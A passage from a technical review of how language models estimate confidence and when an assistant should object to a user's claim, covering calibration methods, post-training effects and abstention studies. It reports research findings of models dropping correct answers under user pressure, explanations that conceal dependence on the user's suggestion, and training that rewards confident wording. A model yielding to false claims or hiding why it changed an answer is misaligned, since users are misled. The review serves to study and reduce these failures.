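Entropy alone can't show whether the user is wrong, because it is 0.72 bits whether sixteen of twenty sampled answers are "safe" and four are "unsafe" or the reverse. The share of samples that contradict the user's claim is more useful. Neither measure can detect an error that the model makes every time, and every sample requires another call to the model.

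**Probes on internal states.** As a model writes, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from them whether an answer is correct. The usual form multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. The developer needs access to the model's internals and a set of checked answers. The probe may learn something that only correlates with correctness in those answers, and then fail when the conversation changes.

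None of these readings is a probability that a developer can safely compare with a threshold until someone has checked it against real outcomes. The usual conversion is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, α and β, to a small set of checked answers. If Z is the raw reading and P is the probability that the answer is correct:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha Z + \beta$$

### What the user's words do to the reading

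Most studies of yielding test whether an uncertain model gives in more easily. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that they seldom test whether the user's belief causes the uncertainty. If it does, a developer who measures confidence after the user has stated a belief is partly measuring the effect of that belief.

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, measured this effect with simulated users who suggested an answer and sometimes said how sure they were. The models either answered factual and reasoning questions or predicted how a conversation would turn out. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 16 percentage points on the questions and 45 points on the predictions, while correct suggestions raised it by 20 and 31 points. Of the Qwen2 explanations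 they examined, 98.5% gave no indication that the answer depended on the suggestion.

Sicilia and colleagues scored the confidence estimates with the Brier score, the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome. The estimates usually became more accurate after a suggestion, but they measured confidence in the model's final answer, which the suggestion had often changed. When every suggestion is correct and the model tends to follow them, its final answers become easier to predict. The researchers also refitted the conversion for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, but a developer rarely knows the mix in advance.

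Their remedy, SyRoUP, adds the user's behaviour to Platt scaling:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha Z + \beta + \gamma_1^{\mathsf T} u + Z\,\gamma_2^{\mathsf T} u$$

The variable u records whether the user made no suggestion, made one without stating any confidence, or made one with low or high confidence. The first γ term raises or lowers the estimate for each case, and the second changes how much the model's own reading counts. The same reading of 0.9 can therefore give a different estimate when the user has suggested no answer than when the model is agreeing with a confident user.

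SyRoUP helped most when the user's stated confidence was calibrated. On the conversation predictions, with the model's confidence taken from token probabilities, ordinary Platt scaling explained none of the variation in whether the model was right, and SyRoUP explained about 5%. When users were right half the time regardless of how sure they said they were, SyRoUP explained only 0.2%. For those users, it did slightly worse than ordinary scaling when using verbalised confidence. False claims of expertise therefore weaken this method too, and even its best result on that task leaves most of the model's errors unpredicted.

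*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated a user's stance ("I think that's wrong") from the alternative answer the user supplies. The main test used 200 trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that first got 119 of them right. When asked to answer again, the model corrected none of its errors and got five of its right answers wrong. Stating the correct answer, without saying the model was wrong, led it to correct 57 errors. Stating a plausible wrong answer led it to change 77 right answers to wrong ones.

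Tran concludes that the model responds to the supplied answer rather than the stance. This holds for corrections, because an objection with no alternative fixed only 12 errors. But the same objection made the model abandon 71 of the 119 right answers, so stance alone can do a lot of harm, even though it doesn't push the model toward any particular answer.

Tran also took four confidence readings from the same conversations. The table shows them before and after a user disputed the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. Lower expected calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better.

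| Reading, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's stated confidence and accuracy both fell, so its confidence was about 0.3 below its accuracy both times. The lower ECE for verbalised confidence therefore doesn't show that the model's self-assessment improved. The probe and the token probabilities became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In this model, the probe's reading rose even on wrong answers that the model kept, so it seemed to track which answer the model was keeping, whether or not that answer was correct.

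P(True) was the most reliable reading under this pressure. When the model abandoned a correct answer, its P(True) for the new answer fell by an average of 0.85. The model was repeating an answer it rated as almost certainly false, so a developer could still have detected the low rating by asking the check question. These findings are mostly exploratory and come from small open models, and Tran did not find the same pattern of changes in every model. They are stronger evidence that the readings can disagree than that P(True) will always be the most reliable.

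A long conversation might also change a model's confidence even if the user never disagrees. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models questions and followed each with four neutral requests, such as one for more detail. On open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 9.4 points, GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed. On factual questions, no model's stated confidence changed.

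The study asked only 15 questions per model in these conversations, so it can't establish much. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) over the five turns was 0.35, 0.12, 0.34, 0.08 and 0.32, which looks more like noise than drift. For disputed facts, the user's opinion is a larger concern than drift.

### Whose answer the model is judging

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In the main experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models saw the same answers either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average gap was 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

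This is compatible with sycophancy, even though it seems like the opposite. The user's message presented the question "with answer", and nobody claimed to believe the answer. A model may be more critical of an answer that nobody endorses and still give in to a person who insists on one.

This bias makes the objection rule's comparison between the model's answer and the user's unfair. Suppose the model would rate two answers equally if a user had supplied both. If one appears as the model's own reply instead, the model may rate it 18 points higher and object to the user without any evidence against her answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as user input when asking for its confidence, which improved calibration without retraining. An assistant could present both its own answer and the user's as user input, without saying whose is whose.

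### Confidence in a reply to a false claim

Even an accurate measure of a model's confidence may not reveal whether the model has accepted a false claim. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something false, and counted how often models produced a "proof". They also asked five models how confident they were in their replies.

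Two Qwen3 models reported higher confidence when they had accepted the false statement, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini usually reported lower confidence. GPT-OSS-120B's confidence was almost the same either way, and its AUROC was about 0.5. The best AUROC for any model was 0.75, so a cut-off strict enough to catch most of the false proofs would also discard many good replies.

Token-level measures did worse. In the smaller Qwen3 model, they showed slightly greater certainty when the model had not accepted the false statement, the opposite of the pattern in its stated confidence. A single rule for all five models, such as "treat low confidence as a sign of yielding", would have been backwards for two of them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

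One likely reason is that the model was asked how confident it was in its reply. A model can be as confident in a bad proof of a claim as in a disproof, so a developer can't infer much about the claim from the model's confidence without also knowing whether the reply accepted or rejected it. Asking for the probability that the claim is true would avoid this ambiguity, although the model could still get the probability wrong.

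### Before or after reading the user's view

An assistant can estimate p in one step, after reading everything the user wrote. Or it can first answer the question without considering her opinion and then adjust for how reliable she is likely to be.

The one-step method takes less computation and keeps all the evidence. If the pharmacist quotes the tablet's leaflet, the assistant should use the quotation. Sicilia and colleagues' estimates were usually better after a suggestion, but they concerned an answer that the user had already influenced. The objection rule depends on whether the user is wrong, and a model that has just adopted her answer is less able to check it.

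The two-step method is usually better because the developer can see and test the weight given to the user's opinion. In a single reading, that weight is hidden and may depend on her tone, her claimed job or whether she names an alternative. The first estimate should include any evidence she supplies, such as the text of the leaflet, but not her opinion.

For the traveller to Bali, the assistant would ask, in a fresh conversation, how long a visitor's passport must remain valid on arrival in Indonesia. It shouldn't ask whether four months is enough, because that hints at her answer. Suppose the resulting estimate, after conversion, is a 70% chance that she is wrong, and travellers are right about such rules 80% of the time. The formula then gives 37%, which is well above the threshold for a mistake that could make her miss the holiday, so the assistant should object.

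The two-step method needs at least one more call to the model, so a developer might reserve it for claims where an error would matter. It is also little use when the model has no independent knowledge. For example, when a user says where her sister lives, her word is nearly all the evidence. If the developer has only a reading taken after the user has made the claim, the conversion should come from conversations in which users had also made claims, as in SyRoUP. That conversion already accounts for the user's reliability, so the developer should not apply it again.

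Asking a question again in a new chat removes the user's influence but does not correct the model's own mistakes. Tran did this for 81 questions on which the model had already repeated a wrong answer once, and the model got none right. Across four models, one retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of these persistent errors, while the best sentence without the answer corrected at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also led the models to abandon 22% to 70% of their correct answers. An assistant that looks up a claim before objecting should therefore check that the page answers the question.

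## What post-training does to a model's confidence

Following the objection rule with bad probabilities can do more harm than staying silent. Suppose a false objection does 4 units of harm and a missed one does 1, the same ratio as for the temple's founding date, so the objection threshold is 0.8. An assistant rates a batch of claims 80% likely to be wrong and objects to all of them. If only 55% of those claims are wrong, each objection does 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 units of harm on average, while silence would have done 0.55.

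Underestimating the chance that a claim is wrong matters most where the threshold for objecting is low, as with drug doses. If the loss is 19 for missing a wrong dose and 1 for objecting to a correct one, the threshold is 5%. An assistant that rates a group of doses 2% likely to be wrong will therefore stay silent. If 10% of them are actually wrong, the average loss per dose is 1.9, compared with 0.9 if it had objected.

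A developer can often repair such errors by using checked claims to rescale the ratings, if the assistant still ranks the claims well. Suppose it gives 100 claims a 95% chance of being wrong and another 100 an 80% chance, but 90 of the first group and 55 of the second are wrong. Rescaling changes the ratings to 90% and 55%, and the assistant then objects only to the first group. It makes ten false objections and misses 55 errors, for a total penalty of 95.

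If training has pushed all 200 ratings up to 95%, the developer can still find out that 72.5% of the claims are wrong. But that figure is below 0.8, so the assistant challenges none of them and misses 145 errors, for a total penalty of 145. Both assistants are now perfectly calibrated on these claims, but the second can no longer tell the two groups apart.

It therefore matters whether training has only made a model's confidence too high, which rescaling can fix, or has also lowered its AUROC.

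### The early evidence

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and continues with preference training. A base model is a model that has had no post-training.

The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, summarise the result: base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training makes their calibration worse even when it improves their accuracy. Also in 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence RLHF-trained models stated in words or numbers could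 be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Developers could therefore use stated confidence instead, provided that training did not distort it too.

Developers have published little about calibration since then. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. Most of the later evidence comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the assistants most people use.

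### Why preference training rewards confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found one way that preference training inflates stated confidence. They added random confidence scores to replies from a standard test set for reward models. The reward models consistently preferred a reply with a score of 7 to 10 over the same reply with a score of 0 to 3, for both good and bad replies. Training against such a reward model makes claims of certainty more common, whether or not the answers are right.

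The trained models fit this account. When Leng and colleagues asked for confidence scores on common-sense questions, models trained with SFT alone gave a wide range of scores, while their preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones. The researchers also trained their own models with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. Accuracy generally improved, but ECE rose and AUROC fell, so rescaling alone could not have fully corrected the scores.

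One proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model on pairs of replies, with each reply shown once with high confidence and once with low confidence. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the better reply when its confidence is high and to the worse reply when its confidence is low. On grade-school maths problems, this lowered the expected calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

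The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is the running average, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A reply that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A reply that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

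Neither method needs an answer key, so both are easy to use. But they treat a reply that the reward model scores highly as if it were correct. If people preferred a reply because it agreed with a user's mistake, either method would train the assistant to repeat the mistake with confidence. The formula also favours extreme statements of confidence. Because the bonus grows in proportion to $s$, the model gets the most reward for claiming 100% confidence in any reply that scores even slightly above average.

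### Training on answers that a program can check

Preference judgments can't be the whole explanation, because confidence also rises in training that doesn't use them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems, mostly in maths and programming, and a program checks its answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its average confidence on a set of competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

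This happens because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Any probability on a wrong answer lowers the expected reward, and the model gains nothing by spreading its probability over several correct solutions. Ma and colleagues prove that, unless the developer adds a term that rewards variety, the reward is highest when a single correct solution has all the probability. On new problems, the model may be just as certain of a wrong solution.

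The effect on calibration is less clear than the rise in confidence suggests. These are the averages over five sets of maths problems, before and after the training:

| Confidence reading | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE improved for both readings because the model got more problems right, which brought its accuracy closer to its already high confidence. But AUROC got worse, and after training, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling can't fix that. A developer who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the training had helped.

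Ma and colleagues also explain why it is hard to train for accuracy and calibration together. In an overconfident model, changes that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, but better calibration requires lower confidence. Their remedy, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence score. It applies the reward for a correct answer only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for accurate confidence only to the score.

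DCPO's target for the confidence score combines the result of one attempt with the success rate over several attempts at the same problem. If the model solves a problem in five of eight attempts and the two parts have equal weight, the target is about 81% for a correct attempt and 31% for a wrong one. DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.556 after ordinary RLVR.

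Ma and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, but its average AUROC was only 0.575. They take this as evidence that corrections after training are not enough. However, the model's plain token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.749, so the classifier may just have been a poor one.

The timing of a confidence measurement also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares confidence before and after a model writes out its reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated beforehand, but afterwards its confidence predicted which completed answers were reliable better than the confidence of models trained with other methods. An assistant trained this way should therefore work through a user's claim before estimating how likely it is to be wrong.

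### Which stage raises confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tracked models' confidence throughout post-training. One model they tested was Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B and whose developers released a copy after every stage. The researchers asked each copy 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

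| Copy of the model | Confident answers, share of all questions | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors increased almost fourteenfold. Much of that increase came from the model answering confidently more often, including when it was correct. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, which is still a serious change. The base model was well calibrated at 95% confidence, but about one in eight of the finished model's answers at that level was wrong. Calibration began to decline with SFT, before any preference training, and worsened with each later stage.

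DPO contributes to overconfidence because it rewards the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies, and the reward keeps growing as the gap widens. Huang and colleagues capped the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was unsure. This reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after one pass.

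The chat format also raises confidence. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the questions as plain text, without conversation markers, confident errors dropped sharply. Changes to the model accounted for about half of the total increase in confident errors over the base model in Mistral 7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. The format may have part of its effect because models tend to assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. Developers should therefore measure confidence in the format that users will see.

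The study also reports that discrimination worsened after post-training, with the AUROC of sampling entropy falling from 0.78 in base models to 0.51. In 68% of the confident errors, the model gave the same false answer when asked repeatedly. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. For Mistral 7B, one table shows accuracy falling after post-training and another shows it rising on both sets of questions.

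### Does rewarding agreement damage calibration?

Preference training might also harm calibration by teaching models to agree with users. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for confident wording, and penalising it for contradicting those answers. On 1,000 exam questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference at least this large would occur about 38% of the time if the training had no effect (p = 0.38), so the experiment does not show a collapse in calibration.

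The experiment does not show that sycophancy training is harmless either. The starting model had already been through ordinary post-training, and before the experiment it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect. The exam questions also contained no user opinions, so the results do not measure the model's confidence when a user makes a false claim.

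Rescaling worked well here. Sahoo fitted a correction on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 in the sycophancy-trained model and from 0.101 to 0.060 in the starting model. Sahoo stresses that a model trained on correct trivia answers did slightly better than the sycophancy-trained model, at 0.037. That difference of 0.005 is small compared with the improvement from rescaling.

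### Where sycophancy comes from

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three families of open models at every stage of training. The table gives the average over the three families.

| Behaviour | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer after rebuttals | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
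| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers need to look for sycophancy in the example replies used for SFT and in earlier training text. They measured sycophancy, not calibration, so their results don't rule out that preference training makes models overconfident.

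*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim placed next to a question, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models largely did not drop an answer after a user objected, but every post-trained model did, including those whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

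The two studies seem to disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, the base of Tülu 3, gave up right answers in 59% of cases, while Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept theirs. The results probably differ because the studies used different objections. Yao and colleagues' plain objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with explanations and citations, and a base model may have been responding to the new claims in them.

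Yao and colleagues also show how overconfidence can hide sycophancy. They measure a model's lead, the logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by the probability of the answer the user suggests. A suggestion changes the model's answer only if it removes the whole lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer 80% and the user's 10%, a lead of about 2.1, and another gives them 97% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that lowers both leads by 2.5 changes the first model's answer but not the second's. If post-training has inflated the second model's confidence, that model will look less sycophantic than it is.

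In conversation, however, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones when an objection included an alternative answer. Better calibration alone would not have fixed this in those models.

### What a model represents and what it answers

An assistant that judges a claim badly may still have the information it needs. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with probes of their internal states. If a probe can identify false statements and the model's answers can't, the model has the information but doesn't use it properly. Laubrock scored the answers and the probes with d′, which measures how well each separates two groups. A score of zero is chance, and a negative score means ranking the groups in the wrong order.

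One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones in every base model. Apertus 1.5 8B's answers scored −0.88 in the base model and 4.54, the highest possible score, after SFT. The score for OLMo 2 7B's answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36. On plain factual statements, post-training changed most models' answers only slightly.

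Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could tell the texts apart, but the models' answers were often no better than chance, and post-training lowered their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, by 0.34 on average. Where Laubrock could compare the stages of post-training, most of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

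Laubrock then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The model became very good at detecting AI writing in news but worse than chance at detecting it in short chat messages, because the features that indicated AI writing in news tended to indicate human writing in chats. A developer who trains an assistant to spot false claims in one subject would need to check that it hasn't become worse in others.

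SFT may also change what a model represents. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probes on *OLMo 2* read information from earlier in the prompt more accurately after SFT (0.953) than in the base model (0.787), with little change after that. The comparison can't establish when the information itself formed.

Laubrock also tested how models use a stated base rate, which is relevant to how an assistant should weigh a user's reliability. Laubrock told the models in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, changing the figure from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of the answer "AI" by about 2.77. In base models, the log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models overshot, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93, although the size of the increase depended on the wording, and post-trained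 models gave more extreme log-odds in general. An assistant told that pharmacists are right 90% of the time could overreact in the same way, which is another reason to apply Bayes' rule outside the model.

### How far preference training is to blame

Preference training is partly responsible for models' poor calibration. Reward models favour confident wording regardless of the answer's quality, and training against them makes stated confidence less accurate and less informative. DPO also raises the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. But confidence starts to rise during SFT and continues to rise under RLVR, so a model would still be overconfident without preference training. The evidence that sycophancy training harms calibration is weak.

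Some measures of a model's confidence can remain useful after post-training even when others don't. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors, but its token probabilities still worked fairly well. Before setting a threshold for challenging users, a developer should compare the AUROC of several measures on the finished model, using conversations in which users make both true and false claims. If one measure separates the two, the developer can rescale it. If none does, the assistant needs further training or an outside source to check claims against.

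## Whether models act on the confidence they report

A model can estimate accurately how likely a user is to be wrong and still choose the wrong reply. Suppose an assistant correctly estimates a 30% chance that a user's claim is wrong. It should object if the claim is a drug dose with a threshold for objecting of 5%, but let the claim pass if it is a temple's founding date with a threshold of 80%. An assistant that responds the same way in both cases gets one of them wrong.

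Most researchers study this by giving a model a simpler choice, to answer a question or abstain, usually by saying "I don't know". Abstaining and objecting both require the model to compare a probability with a cut-off that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so a model that can't adjust its abstentions to the stakes will probably have trouble adjusting its objections.

When the consequences of a wrong answer are worse, a model should answer less often, but when the consequences of a user's mistake are worse, it should object more often. A model that answers too readily might also correct people too readily, or it might simply do what they ask without objecting. Most of these tests also give abstaining a fixed score, whereas staying silent about a wrong dose can do harm. In most of them, the model doesn't have to contradict anyone because no user has stated an opinion.

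### Penalties that models ignore

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval to see whether models become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes grows. They gave ten models the scoring rule with each question. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0 to 100. The models also stated their confidence.

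Song and colleagues' monitor used the same scoring, so answering is again worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100.

The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was about 67%. At that confidence and a penalty of 100, answering loses 32 points on average, while abstaining loses none. The models' choices matched the optimal rule well for penalties up to 5, but low penalties favour answering, which the models did at every penalty.

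Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. The table shows the average scores of three of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that always abstained would get 0 and one that was always wrong would get nearly −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that matched the rule | Score, model's own choices | Score, rule imposed |
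|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The rule raised all ten models' scores, but every score stayed below zero, so each model would have done better by refusing every question. The models' confidence on this exam was very inaccurate, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85. Much of the gain therefore came from answering less, and these results are weak evidence that the models' confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

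Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are better evidence. GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) there was only 0.09, yet its choices matched the rule 16% of the time at penalties of 10 and above. Imposing the rule raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007. On easy maths problems, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because that model understated how often it was right.

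Wang and colleagues also told the ten models, all released in 2025, to base their decision on their confidence and abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference, which they attribute to a deep-seated tendency to answer. The prompts may have contributed, since both versions of the prompt also told the model to "provide your best answer". Neither version stated the minimum confidence as a percentage, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

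### Announcing a reward for abstaining

A different prompt, from *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), had much more effect. It stated a payoff of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, asked for the model's confidence, and included five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Answering with confidence c is worth 2c − 1 points on average, so a model should answer only if c is at least 70%.

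Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The researchers then made the model guess on the questions it had declined to answer. Counting those guesses, it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and given 81% of its correct ones.

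Every part of the prompt helped. Without the payoffs, the model answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of them wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, so it also withheld many correct answers. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% wrong.

However, the payoffs did not work by making the model calculate expected scores. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 changed the share of its wrong answers that the model withheld by less than one percentage point, although the minimum confidence for answering should have risen to 99.4%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share by about 30 percentage points. At that reward the model should never have answered, because a correct answer earned only one point, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

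This fits RiskEval, where models also ignored the penalty. Subtracting 0.4 from each I-CALM payoff gives +0.6 for a correct answer, −1.4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a model that maximised its expected score would make the same choices as under a RiskEval penalty of about 2.3. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, and it abstained much more under I-CALM, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that I-CALM described abstaining as worth points, though the questions and the rest of the prompt also differed.

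I-CALM did not always beat the simpler method of withholding a model's least confident answers. When Zong and colleagues applied that method to GPT-5 mini, keeping as many answers as I-CALM did, only 32% of the remaining answers were wrong. I-CALM did better on the other two models they compared, especially Llama 3 8B. A developer writing a prompt for objections could similarly describe a well-founded doubt as valuable to the user, but would need to test whether this produces better objections or just more of them.

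### Changing confidence from inside the model

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to contradict RiskEval. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured confidence in the chosen option from calibrated token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

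GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. The model was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

GPT-4o abstained only somewhat more often on questions it would have got wrong than on those it would have got right. Abstaining cut its right answers from 637 to 300 and its wrong ones from 363 to 134, a loss of more than half of the right answers and about 63% of the wrong ones. A model can therefore use its confidence consistently and still lose too many right answers for the errors it avoids.

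Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its hidden states on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on 25 where that preference was weak. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Adding the difference to its hidden states cut abstention to as little as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to as much as 66.5%.

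This is strong evidence that something in those hidden states controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone, because the two sets of questions also differed in how strongly the model leaned toward abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acted on it. However, their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of choosing "abstain", which is very close to the behaviour they are trying to explain.

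In their last experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. Abstention rose with the percentage, but not by the right amount. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. With the original instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best, so a developer can't assume, without checking the wording, that a model will follow a stated threshold.

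### What stated confidence predicts

Stated confidence may predict what a model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence before they were told they could abstain. Each model was then shown its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

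Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the models' confidence statements predicted whether they would abstain and whether their answers were right. The score for abstention was 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted abstention about as well as they predicted correctness.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model always abstains below 70%, its confidence predicts its abstentions perfectly, but an answer given with 70% confidence can still be right or wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness about as well as guessing, with a median of 0.49. The test depends on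 token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer, which is less likely in models that reason at length first.

The decision whether to abstain also seems to form early. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94 from the hidden states just after the model had answered, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

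If judgments about users' claims work the same way, an assistant that reports an 80% chance that the user is wrong is mostly reporting that it is ready to object. Its reported confidence and its behavior would then agree even when both were wrong. To catch these errors, a developer would need to check the reported confidence against the facts, as well as checking that the assistant objects when it reports high confidence.

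### Whether these findings conflict

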